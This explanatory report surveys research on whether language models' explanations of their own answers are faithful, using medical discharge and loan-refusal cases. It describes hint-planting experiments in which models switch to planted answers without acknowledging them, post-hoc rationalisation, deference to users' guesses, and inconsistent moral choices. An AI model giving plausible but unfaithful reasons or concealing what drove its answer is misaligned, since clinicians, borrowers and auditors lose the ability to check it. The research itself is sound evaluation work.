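# Relying on language models' explanations of their own decisions in medicine and finance

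## How language models enter medical and financial decisions

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Developers first fit the program's billions of internal numbers to a huge body of writing, then train it further to answer questions in ways people find useful. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products that run on such models. People now ask them about chest pains, test results, loans and savings, and they nearly always give reasons with their answers.

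The reasons a language model gives for its decisions are also generated text. When a doctor asks a model why it recommended a scan, the model generates its reply with the same next-token procedure that produced the recommendation, and this procedure doesn't consult a record of what led to the recommendation. Text that a model generates to explain its own answer is called a self-explanation, whether it comes before or after the answer.

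A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so these steps can change the answer, and they often improve it. A rationale written after the answer can't have influenced it. But even a chain of thought can leave out whatever mattered most, because the model does a great deal of arithmetic between tokens that never turns into words. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) notes that models produce these step-by-step rationales by default, and cites work that treats the chain of thought as a form of data augmentation (roughly, extra text that makes a good answer more likely) rather than as human-like reasoning. On that view, the steps can be useful without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. Researchers have repeatedly found explanations that misreport the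 cause of an answer.

### Two cases and three arrangements

In one invented case, a 54-year-old woman with diabetes arrives at an emergency department after two hours of chest pressure that began after a heavy meal. Her electrocardiogram looks normal, and so does her first blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. A junior doctor types all this into a language model, adds "I think this is reflux", and asks whether she can go home. The model recommends discharge and cites the meal, the normal electrocardiogram and the normal troponin, but doesn't mention the doctor's guess. The reasons it gives are reasonable, although troponin can take hours to rise. The doctor can't tell from the explanation whether the model would have given the same answer without the guess.

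In the other case, a lender refuses a man's application for a $12,000 personal loan. The lender's scoring model, a conventional statistical program, estimated his risk of default at 17%, compared with an average of 9% for applicants. To find out why, the lender computes a feature attribution, a numerical estimate of how much each input contributed to an output. The best-known kind, the SHAP value, divides the difference between this applicant's estimated risk and the average into contributions that add up to it. The difference here is 8 percentage points: his debts relative to his income added 4, several recent credit applications added 3, and a short time in his job added 2, while a clean payment record subtracted 1. A language model then turns these numbers into a letter, which gives his debts and short employment as the reasons for the refusal but omits the recent credit applications.

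The language model has a different job in each case. The doctor's model gives advice, and a person decides. In the loan case, another system makes the decision and the language model only puts it into words. A language model could also both make the decision and explain it, as it would if the lender had it read the man's file, refuse him and write the letter with no other person or system involved.

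In practice, these arrangements differ in what the explanation can be checked against. The lender can compare a narrator's letter with the SHAP values and see that the second-largest factor is missing. (Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, note that attribution methods approximate a model after it has been trained, so the letter can match the values even when the values are inaccurate.) When the language model itself produced the answer, there is no such record in readable form, and an outsider's main way to check the explanation is to change the case and see what happens to the answer. When a human makes the decision, the model's explanation may not explain it at all, because the doctor may send the woman home for the doctor's own reasons.

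Real systems don't always fit a single category. Cheng and colleagues describe a typical mortgage workflow in which an AI system proposes approval or denial, a loan officer reviews the proposal and makes the final decision, and the applicant receives the outcome with an explanation. Formally, the AI system only advises, but if the officer accepts nearly every proposal with little scrutiny, it is hard to distinguish from a system that decides alone.

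### Use in medicine

The best count of clinical use covers OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' medical questions. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, an account of a study published in JAMA on 15 October 2026. Clinicians sent about 270 million queries over the period. Of these, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, while diagnosis made up 13.9%. The chest-pain question is therefore less typical than a question about how to treat a patient.

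Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) covered 952,008 verified clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence. The study measured use, so it can't show whether the answers were right or whether patients did better. In every specialty, at least 35% of the questions were about some other field of medicine, and in emergency medicine the share reached 88%. An emergency doctor asking about a rare skin disease has much less to go on besides the explanation than a cardiologist asking about a heart, who has a fair chance of spotting a bad reason.

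The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which polled 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026, reports in its headline that over 80% use AI professionally. This slightly overstates use, because the 81% combines the 72% who had at least one AI use in their practice with another 9% who weren't sure what their practice offered. The survey covers all kinds of AI, not only language models. It found that 39% used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, and 17% used it to assist diagnosis, up from 12%.

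Bagla (2026) found that two-thirds of the hospital doctors in a US survey had taken up AI without institutional oversight, mostly to supplement their own judgement and in fewer than a quarter of their patient encounters. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital early in 2026 and found that 44.4% used generative AI, nearly always ChatGPT, at least weekly for documents such as discharge summaries and referral letters. The next doctor will use these documents to make decisions. The paper also cites a 2025 survey in which one in four British general practitioners had used such tools.

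Patients use the same products with no clinician present. OpenAI opened ChatGPT's Health feature to US users on 23 July 2026. The feature lets people connect medical records and Apple Health data, so that the model can compare a new blood result with earlier ones. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health-related questions each week. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* gives the January figure as 230 million. Both figures come from OpenAI, and "health-related" covers anything from a walking routine to a suspected heart attack. Independent polls also show widespread use, though on a smaller scale. A 2026 poll by the research organisation KFF, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*, found that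 about a third of US adults turn to chatbots for health advice and 19% use them to interpret test results. A West Health–Gallup survey from late 2025, summarised by epocrates, put the share closer to one in four, or more than 66 million people.

Insurance authorisation is the least clear of the medical uses. In January 2026 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Patients there need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, and private technology companies review the requests with AI tools. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) reports that the companies earn a share of the savings when a request doesn't end in a paid claim, but lose their payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. It adds that a human clinician must review every denial. By several accounts, the pilot has gone badly. The Electronic Frontier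 Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records and released about 1,000 pages in September 2026. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes them as evidence of widespread delays and denials and of reports of patient harm. Human review seems to change some outcomes. Early figures in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, from one state and a short period, show the approval rate rising to 84% after physicians looked again at requests that had failed at first.

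It is unclear whether WISeR uses language models at all. EFF acknowledges that little is known about the vendors' systems. Each vendor uses its own proprietary algorithm, and Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that one vendor, Humata, and the federal agency in charge both declined to disclose the logic of Humata's. A patient who receives a denial therefore can't tell whether its wording came from the system that judged the request, a separate system that put the decision into words, or the clinician who signed it.

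### Use in finance

Finance seems to have no public count comparable to OpenEvidence's, and the share of loan decisions that involve a language model is unknown. Lenders have relied on AI in a wider sense for years, mostly scoring models. Cheng and colleagues give a good reason why chatbots haven't replaced these models. General-purpose language models often predict worse on tabular data, such as the rows and columns of a loan file, than gradient boosting, an older method that combines many small decision trees. The obvious division of labour is for the scoring model to score and the language model to write, as in the refused-loan case.

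LEXMA is an attempt to have one model both decide on mortgage applications and explain its decisions. It is a small language model trained on public US mortgage records to write out its reasoning, then an explanation, then a prediction of approval or denial. LEXMA is a research system, not a bank's product, but it shows what underwriting would look like if the same model made and explained the decision.

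Language models can also write explanations for fraud review. A scoring system flags a card payment, and a language model drafts the note that an analyst reads before blocking or releasing it. Financial advice is more like the case of the patient at home. Someone asks a general chatbot whether to clear a credit card or start investing, reads a paragraph of reasons and acts on it, and no adviser sees the exchange. In the spring of 2026, *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) described banks as racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose bots. Unlike a credit score, which does one thing, the same language model can draft a refusal letter and summarise a fraud alert.

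### What users see of the reasoning

Products differ in how much of the chain of thought they display. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, withheld the raw text and showed users a summary. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, displayed all of it. A summary is itself generated text, and it may omit the step that mattered. When a user asks "why?" after an answer, the model writes a rationale after the fact, regardless of what the product displayed before.

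It is often hard to know in advance what kind of explanation a user will get. When OpenAI announced Health in ChatGPT, it described permissions, data protection and testing by physicians at some length, but not how much of the model's reasoning a patient would see. Citations are valuable because they let a doctor open the paper and check the claim, but they don't show why the model favoured one treatment over another. Borrowers who are refused a loan usually see the least, because the letter they receive includes neither the score nor the attributions behind it.

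### Who reads the reasons, and what for

People use a language model's explanation as evidence that its answer is right, as an account of how it reached the answer, and as advice on what to do next. The same explanation can work well for one of these purposes and badly for another.

The emergency doctor mostly wants evidence. She can check the model's reasons against the patient and her own medical knowledge. If she remembers that a troponin test at two hours proves little, she will catch the mistake without knowing how the model works. If she misses it and the woman returns that night with a heart attack, the hospital's auditor will want to know whether the words "I think this is reflux" changed the model's recommendation. If they did, the same thing will happen to other patients, and a list of sound clinical considerations won't help the auditor find out. The patient needs to know which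 symptoms should bring her back to the hospital.

In lending, too, different readers need different explanations. A loan officer wants precise, risk-focused reasons that point to items in the file, while an applicant needs plain, courteous reasons he can act on. Cheng and colleagues warn that prompting the model to speak first as an underwriter and then as a letter-writer can change the decision along with the explanation. To address this, LEXMA trains the tone separately from the part of the model that decides approval or denial. An auditor or bank examiner has no use for tone and wants to know whether the stated reasons are the ones that moved the score. This also matters under US law, which requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal.

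The man who was refused a $12,000 loan uses the letter mainly as advice on how to get a different decision. Lawyers and computer scientists call the changes a refused person could make to get one "recourse". The letter mentions his debts and short time in his job, so he sensibly pays down a credit card. He also applies to four other lenders that week, because nothing in the letter suggested that applications count against him, and his credit score gets worse.

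## Faithful, plausible and correct explanations

Everything in the letter to the refused borrower was true, and he believed it, but it misled him by leaving things out. In a case like his, it is easy to confuse three properties of an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports the factors that caused the model's output, plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and correct if its claims about the case are true and support the answer.

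The case of the woman with chest pain shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful or correct. Suppose a tester deletes the doctor's words "I think this is reflux" and runs the case again, and the model now recommends keeping her in hospital instead of discharging her. That would mean the doctor's guess decided the original recommendation, so the explanation, which cited only her meal and her normal tests, was unfaithful. It was also incorrect, because the troponin test was done too early to rule out a heart attack. Had the model written "I recommend discharge because you think this is reflux", the explanation would have been faithful, but no doctor would accept that as a reason for sending her home.

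Now suppose another model keeps her in for a second blood test and explains that diabetes can mask the usual signs of a heart attack. The explanation is correct, but a junior doctor who never learned this may find it implausible. It may also be unfaithful. Perhaps the model would have sent her home if the notes hadn't mentioned a free bed on the ward.

Readers can't tell from an explanation's wording alone whether it is faithful. If deleting the guess had not changed the recommendation, and a raised troponin had reversed it, the first explanation would have been faithful with exactly the same wording, even though the medical reasoning it described was bad.

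Plausibility also depends on the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson when a doctor would notice flawed reasoning. They argue that self-explanations are highly plausible and potentially useful, though their faithfulness is questionable. They therefore want researchers to also measure whether an explanation is actionable, meaning that it helps someone decide and act well. Faithfulness still matters, because in their view nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

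### Four conditions

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness into four conditions.

Causal relevance means that each stated step matters to the answer. If a tester replaces a step with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer, that step didn't matter. Causal dependence means that the answer comes from the stated reasoning. For example, a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm has a perimeter of 30 cm. If someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt, a model may still write out the usual steps, answer 32 cm and never mention the line it copied.

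Reasoning is complete if it discloses every factor that was critical to the answer. It doesn't have to include the model's internal arithmetic. The discharge explanation leaves out the doctor's guess, so it is incomplete if that guess was decisive.

Soundness means that the reasoning meets the standards of its field, such as logic or law. Barez and colleagues grant that a model can reason badly and report it accurately, so soundness isn't strictly required, yet they also call all four conditions jointly necessary. Counting soundness as part of correctness is cleaner, because a faithful account of unsound reasoning would be very useful to an auditor investigating a bad discharge.

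Some failures to meet these conditions are more serious than others. Researchers who examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal workings found that it added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. Barez and colleagues class explanations like this as lossy rather than false, and useful if someone validates them. They call an explanation "actively misleading" only when a bias in the prompt produced the answer and the reasoning rationalised it.

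### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test for explanations that leave out what influenced a model's answer. As Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin's team arranged example questions so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues used a similar method on newer models in 2025. They planted answers in prompts and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

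Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, meaning models whose developers publish the internal numbers so that anyone can run them. It works like this:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with no hint.
2. It answers the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If the answer switches to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced the model. All other cases drop out.
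4. A judge, here another language model, reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges the hint as a reason for the answer.

The experiment used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of these, and the models acknowledged it in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

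How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on its type. They did so 79.4% of the time when the prompt claimed to contain an answer taken from a database without authorisation, 53.9% when it gave the professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it claimed that the model itself had given that answer before. This is a concern for hospitals, where a prompt that includes "I think this is reflux" is much more like the professor's opinion than the unauthorised answer, so models may be less likely to acknowledge it.

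Readers are also more likely to see the hint acknowledged in the reasoning trace than in the final answer. Young searched for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a keyword search can't establish that, and selecting one option doesn't call for a long answer. Still, a doctor using a product that shows only the final answer would have missed about two thirds of these mentions, and all of them with GPT-OSS-120B.

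DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, against 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the scores differ because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and his judge applied a broader standard. The scoring method alone can change the result substantially. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), scored the same 10,276 cases by three methods. A search for telltale phrases gave 74.4%, the same search backed by a panel of three language models gave 82.6%, and a single stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7%.

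For the professor hint, the panel method classified 97.3% of the cases as faithful and the strict judge 53.9%. The strict judge rejected 883 cases that the panel method counted as faithful, and the reverse happened in only 2. In those 883 cases, the chain of thought mentioned the professor but, according to the strict judge, didn't present the professor's view as a reason for the answer. The models' rankings also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the panel method and seventh under the strict judge.

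So it makes little sense to compare acknowledgement rates from different studies. But even under the most lenient of the three scoring methods, about one in six influenced answers contains no acknowledgement of the influence.

### Deleting steps, and what an omission proves

Another kind of test changes the model's reasoning rather than the question. The tester cuts the chain of thought short, inserts a mistake or replaces it all with dots, then lets the model answer. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably had little effect on it. Lanham and colleagues ran such tests on Claude models in 2023 and found that the effect varied a lot from task to task. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still answers that the square root of 144 is 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted.

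The result can be hard to interpret. Models often have several internal routes to an answer, so when a tester blocks one, another may produce the same answer. Conversely, an edited chain may be so unlike the model's own writing that its unfamiliarity alone changes the answer. The test also only applies to reasoning written before the answer, though a rationale written afterwards can still describe the causes accurately.

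Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used tests of this kind to challenge the hint test. They argue that it confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, so any written explanation has to leave some of it out, and the hint may be part of what is omitted.

The researchers first reproduced the usual finding that chains of thought are often unfaithful. On three small models, the hint test marked at least 80% of the influenced chains as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on the same chains. Replacing the chain with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. They also made a model unlearn single reasoning steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

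Next they sampled many chains of thought per question and calculated the chance that at least one in a batch mentioned the hint. With the professor hint and 16 attempts, the chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two models. When hints were hidden in metadata or in small black squares beside an option, extra attempts barely raised the chance for the small models.

One experiment tests whether a hint can influence a model's answer through its written reasoning, rather than only directly. The tester removes the hint from the question but pastes in the reasoning that the model wrote when the hint was there. If the hinted answer becomes more likely, the hint must have influenced the answer through the reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentions it. With the professor hint, this happened in every small model and every task. The equivalent in the emergency department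 would be a guess about reflux that leads the model to write at length about the heavy meal and say little about the timing of the troponin test. That reasoning would actually produce the recommendation, but it wouldn't reveal that the guess had biased it.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and reply that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. That is a little quick, but there is a better reply in their own definition, which makes completeness part of faithfulness. Much of the dispute is then about a word. An auditor who wants to know whether the guess changed the recommendation gets no help from reasoning that carried its influence silently, and the doctor reads one explanation, not sixteen. What Zaman and Srivastava do establish is that a chain of thought which fails the hint test may still contain real causes. That is a reason to run further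 tests on it before throwing it away. (Their own judge of whether a chain mentioned the hint was poor, with 36% precision and 31% recall, but the results of the dots and unlearning tests held up when they kept only chains with no hint words at all.)

Barez and colleagues discuss research suggesting that a model needs its chain of thought to work through difficult problems, in which case its answer would depend more on the written steps. They conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task.

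### Changing the case

Hints about Stanford professors are artificial, but a counterfactual test can also use the ordinary contents of a case. The tester changes one feature and checks whether the output responds as the explanation implies it should. If the model cites a normal troponin result, the tester changes it to a raised one and expects a different recommendation. If the model never mentions the patient's sex, the tester changes that and expects the recommendation to stay the same. The test for the doctor's guess is also counterfactual.

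Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such tests work well on language models. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and even a missing comma can affect its answer. It may also ignore the changed text and answer from what it learned in training. For example, models still assign a sentiment to a review after testers have removed every word that expressed one. An unnatural edit can also make the model refuse to answer or behave oddly in some other way.

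These are good reasons to test more carefully. A tester can run each version many times and compare how often each recommendation appears, and can add a harmless rewording to see how much the answers vary when nothing relevant has changed. Interactions between features are harder to deal with. If either diabetes or age would be enough for the model to keep the woman in hospital, removing only one of them won't change the recommendation, and a tester who changes one feature at a time might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

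### Predicting the next answer

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers on related cases. This is close to what users want from an explanation. Someone who learns that the model relied on the troponin result should be able to guess its answer for the next patient.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned the idea into a score. An observer, in their study also a language model, sees a case, the answer and a related case, and predicts the answer to the related one. It then makes the prediction again with the explanation in view. Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible:

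$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For 20 related patients, the observer might correctly predict 14 of the model's answers (70%) without explanations and 16 (80%) with them. The gain is 10 percentage points out of a possible 30, so NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. A score of 100% would mean perfect prediction with the explanations, zero would mean they didn't help, and a negative score would mean they made the predictions worse.

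The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases covering topics such as heart disease, diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Both cases in each pair came from the same real dataset and differed in at most two features. This partly addresses the criticism of counterfactual tests, because features can change together and bizarre edits are avoided. Five models, some of them among the 18, served as observers.

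Every model's explanations reduced the observers' errors. The reduction (NSG) ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. Larger proprietary models didn't reliably do better than smaller ones. NSG varied more with the subject. Averaged over all models, it was 43% on a diabetes dataset and 6% on the moral dilemmas.

Hong and Roth (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using human participants as well as language models. Explanations made people more confident and their predictions more accurate. How much the explanations helped depended on how the researchers built the related questions.

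Any sensible explanation of an answer might help prediction, even if it doesn't report what caused the answer. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one that a model from a different family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example) had written for the same answer. The model's own explanation did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. They read this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Herrewijnen and colleagues think real introspection is unlikely, since a model cannot observe the process that produced its answer. Mayne and colleagues' result counts somewhat against that view. But the other model's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what the observers learned was available to any capable model that saw the case and the answer.

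The same study calls an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model and about 7% for the frontier models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. With the men and women swapped, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved the same way.

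In a shorter account of their work on simulatability, Mayne and colleagues also favour it because they think frontier models have stopped falling for hints, so hint tests no longer work. That looks premature, since the models that Young tested, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026, still switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of runs. The two approaches also measure different things. A hint test covers one known influence that somebody planted, while simulatability measures how much an explanation conveys about the model's behaviour in general, including influences that nobody thought to plant.

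### Training for simulatability

If observers can score a model's explanations, developers can use the scores to train the model. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with models of up to 235 billion parameters. They gave a model two versions of a question, one with a planted cue and one without. A second model read the first model's reasoning on one version and predicted its answer to the other. When the prediction was wrong, they had the first model rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence, then trained it to prefer the rewritten reasoning.

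On planted cues, training added about 35 points to a score that balances catching real influence against false alarms. On one set of logic questions, the observer caught 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. Simply instructing a model to be faithful worked much less well. In one example, a user asks whether she was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and says she doesn't think so. The trained model writes that people would typically judge it unacceptable, but that it will adjust its answer to her view.

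That is a large improvement in disclosure, but it does not improve the answer. Hase and Potts say that the trained model may defer to users as much as before. In the chest-pain case, such a model would still recommend discharge but would add that it was following the doctor's suggestion, so she would at least know to discount the recommendation.

In some cases, the method helped by far less than 35 points. On related questions with no planted cue, prediction improved by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets that gain came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning text. The gains from training on cues didn't carry over to these ordinary questions. Training on cues also helped little with cues against an option, such as a doctor writing "I doubt it's her heart". The score for those rose from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour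 of an option.

### How much research takes faithfulness for granted

Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain of thought, and used GPT-4o to sort them by how much each relied on it as an explanation. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or the safety argument would fail if the chain of thought didn't reflect the model's actual computation. The share was 14 of 35 papers in medicine (40%) and 3 of 13 in law and finance (23%). The team also checked the papers in these fields by hand. With only 13 papers in law and finance, a single paper shifts the share by almost 8 points, so that figure shows little more than that such papers exist. The medical figure is more reliable because it covers more papers. The overall share didn't decline over the period, although Turpin and colleagues had warned in 2023 that chain-of-thought explanations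 can be unfaithful.

### One patient, one explanation

All these scores are averages, and Mayne and colleagues warn that theirs may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. In the example with 20 patients, the observer went from 14 correct predictions to 16. The explanations may have led the observer to correct two predictions and make no new mistakes, or to correct five and make three new mistakes. NSG is 33% either way. A doctor also can't tell from a misleading rate of 7% whether the explanation on her screen is misleading, and a misleading explanation can read as well as any other. In early experiments, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped more when the model stated higher confidence, but that is also a tendency across many cases.

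To find out what influenced the model's recommendation for the woman with chest pain, someone has to test her case. An auditor could run it twelve times with the words "I think this is reflux" and twelve times without them. If the model recommends discharge eleven times with the guess and three times without it, the guess affected the recommendation in her case, whatever the model's average score. The auditor won't know whether the free bed on the ward also had an effect unless someone thinks to test the case without that line too.

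## Evidence from medical tasks

Most experiments on medical explanations use exam questions because they come with an answer key and a program can mark thousands of them. The usual source is MedQA, a public collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and asks for the diagnosis or the next treatment.

Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 of these questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 92%, 86% and 89% right. The models also had to write up to five reasoning steps and, for each step, copy the words of the question that supported it. The researchers then blacked out the words for one step at a time and asked the question again. On average, this changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

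The paper interprets this as likely evidence of rationalisation after the fact, and adds that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them. The second claim is weaker than it sounds, because a removal can only correct an answer that was wrong to begin with, and ChatGPT's correction rate is based on the eight questions it got wrong. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points for all three models.

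The team also put the correct option at B in every example question, a variant of the fixed-position trick that had misled GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in 2023. This had little effect on the newer models, which chose B 1% or 2% of the time when it was wrong.

The researchers added hints that pointed to a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". Claude chose that option in 80% of cases, ChatGPT in 74% and Gemini in 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. A prompt that states the correct answer looks a lot like an instruction, so following it isn't very surprising, but giving clinical reasons for the answer without mentioning the hint is harder to excuse.

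Five physicians and ten lay readers rated the three models' replies to 30 medical questions from the online forum r/AskDocs. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest on accuracy, completeness and urgency, and lowest on potential harm. The lay readers liked all three models about equally. If anything, they found ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when the physicians rated those replies more accurate and complete. The physicians' ratings of qualities such as logic, accuracy and potential harm measure correctness, though the paper describes them as assessments of faithfulness.

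### Cited evidence that changes nothing

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar deletion test on 150 MedQA questions and six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Google's medical model MedGemma-27B. They defined three scores:

- The Explanation Stability Index measures whether a model reasons the same way each time. The model answers a question ten times, and a program averages the similarity in meaning between every pair of explanations.
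- The Causal Faithfulness Score (CFS) measures whether the cited evidence matters. The model names five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers delete each one from the question in turn.
- The Perturbation Stability Score measures whether the answer survives three harmless rewordings of the question.

The second score is a simple fraction:

$$\text{CFS} = \frac{\text{cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer}}{\text{all cited concepts}}$$

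The score averaged 23.3%, or slightly more than one concept in five. Correct answers scored lower (0.212) than incorrect ones (0.398), which Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. Models that repeated their answers more consistently also scored lower. Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited. Bolla and colleagues conclude that clinicians can learn little from a correct answer, a consistent answer or a second model's agreement about whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

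The paper's own figures suggest that noise explains part of this. Harmless rewording changed OpenBioLLM-8B's answer 51% of the time, while deleting a concept it had cited changed the answer 28% of the time. The figures were 30% and 28% for GLM-4.7-Flash, and 14% and 13% for MiniMax-M2.5. So in half of the models, deleting a supposed reason changed the answer no more often than rephrasing the question did. Deletion had more effect than rewording on DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma and GPT-4o-mini, but some of those changes must also be noise.

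Noise would also contribute to the correctness paradox. Models are often uncertain about the questions they get wrong, and an uncertain model's answer changes easily when any part of the question changes. This raises the model's CFS without making its explanation more faithful.

### Redundant clues

A clue that the model used can also get a low score if another clue supports the same diagnosis. If the woman with chest pain had arrived with an electrocardiogram typical of a heart attack and a very high troponin, either would have been enough for the diagnosis. Deleting them one at a time would give both low scores, even though a model that cited both might have used both.

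*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) makes the general argument that if a model has *k* independent lines of reasoning, each sufficient for the answer, removing one step disrupts at most 1/*k* of them. With two or more such lines, the answer survives the removal of any one step. For this reason, Afolabi and colleagues call their 10% a lower bound, and Bolla and colleagues list redundant clues among their study's limitations.

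The results fit redundancy quite well. MiniMax's CFS was 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, and a question may be easy precisely because it contains four clues that point to the same disease. Bolla and colleagues suspect that the model takes shortcuts on the easy questions. A third possibility is that the model saw the question in training, since MedQA is public, and can recall the answer with half the text missing. In that case, the evidence it cites really doesn't affect its answer. Deleting one clue at a time can't distinguish between these explanations.

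Deleting cited clues in combination is a better test than deleting them one at a time. Five clues give only 32 combinations, which a program can run in minutes. If the answer stays the same when either of two clues is deleted but changes when both are, the clues were redundant and the model was right to cite them. If the answer stays the same when all the cited clues are deleted, something else was enough to produce it. A tester can also keep only the cited clues to see whether they are enough by themselves.

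*SAE-Audit* (2026) applied both checks to 250 clinical-trial protocols. Two language models predicted, among other things, whether a trial would be completed, and quoted up to five passages as evidence. After the researchers deleted all the passages that deepseek-v4-flash had cited, it gave exactly the same probability for 37% of the protocols. Redundancy among the cited passages can't explain this, because all of them were deleted, but protocols repeat information, so the same evidence may have remained elsewhere in the document. A small shift could also be missed if the model gives round numbers. The researchers also found that 16% to 19% of the models' quotations weren't in the protocol at all.

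Using a probability is a good idea in itself, because losing one of several clues may lower a model's confidence without changing its answer. Researchers can also reverse a clue instead of deleting it. If the troponin result changes from raised to normal, the clues no longer all agree and the model has to weigh them. But someone with medical training must first establish that the reversal should change the answer.

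### Reasoning that misses the edit

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four medical benchmarks, using 30 kinds of edit to the questions or the chain of thought and generating about 364,000 answers. Some edits changed the question, for example by turning "mild" into "severe", negating a symptom, or swapping the patient's age or sex. Others damaged the chain of thought by cutting it short, deleting a step or replacing a key term.

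Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that a model missed the edit, so Xu and colleagues also checked the reasoning text. They counted a case as decoupled if the chain of thought didn't reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same. This happened in 72.9% of cases among the 11 models whose reasoning they could read. For example, one question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same drug.

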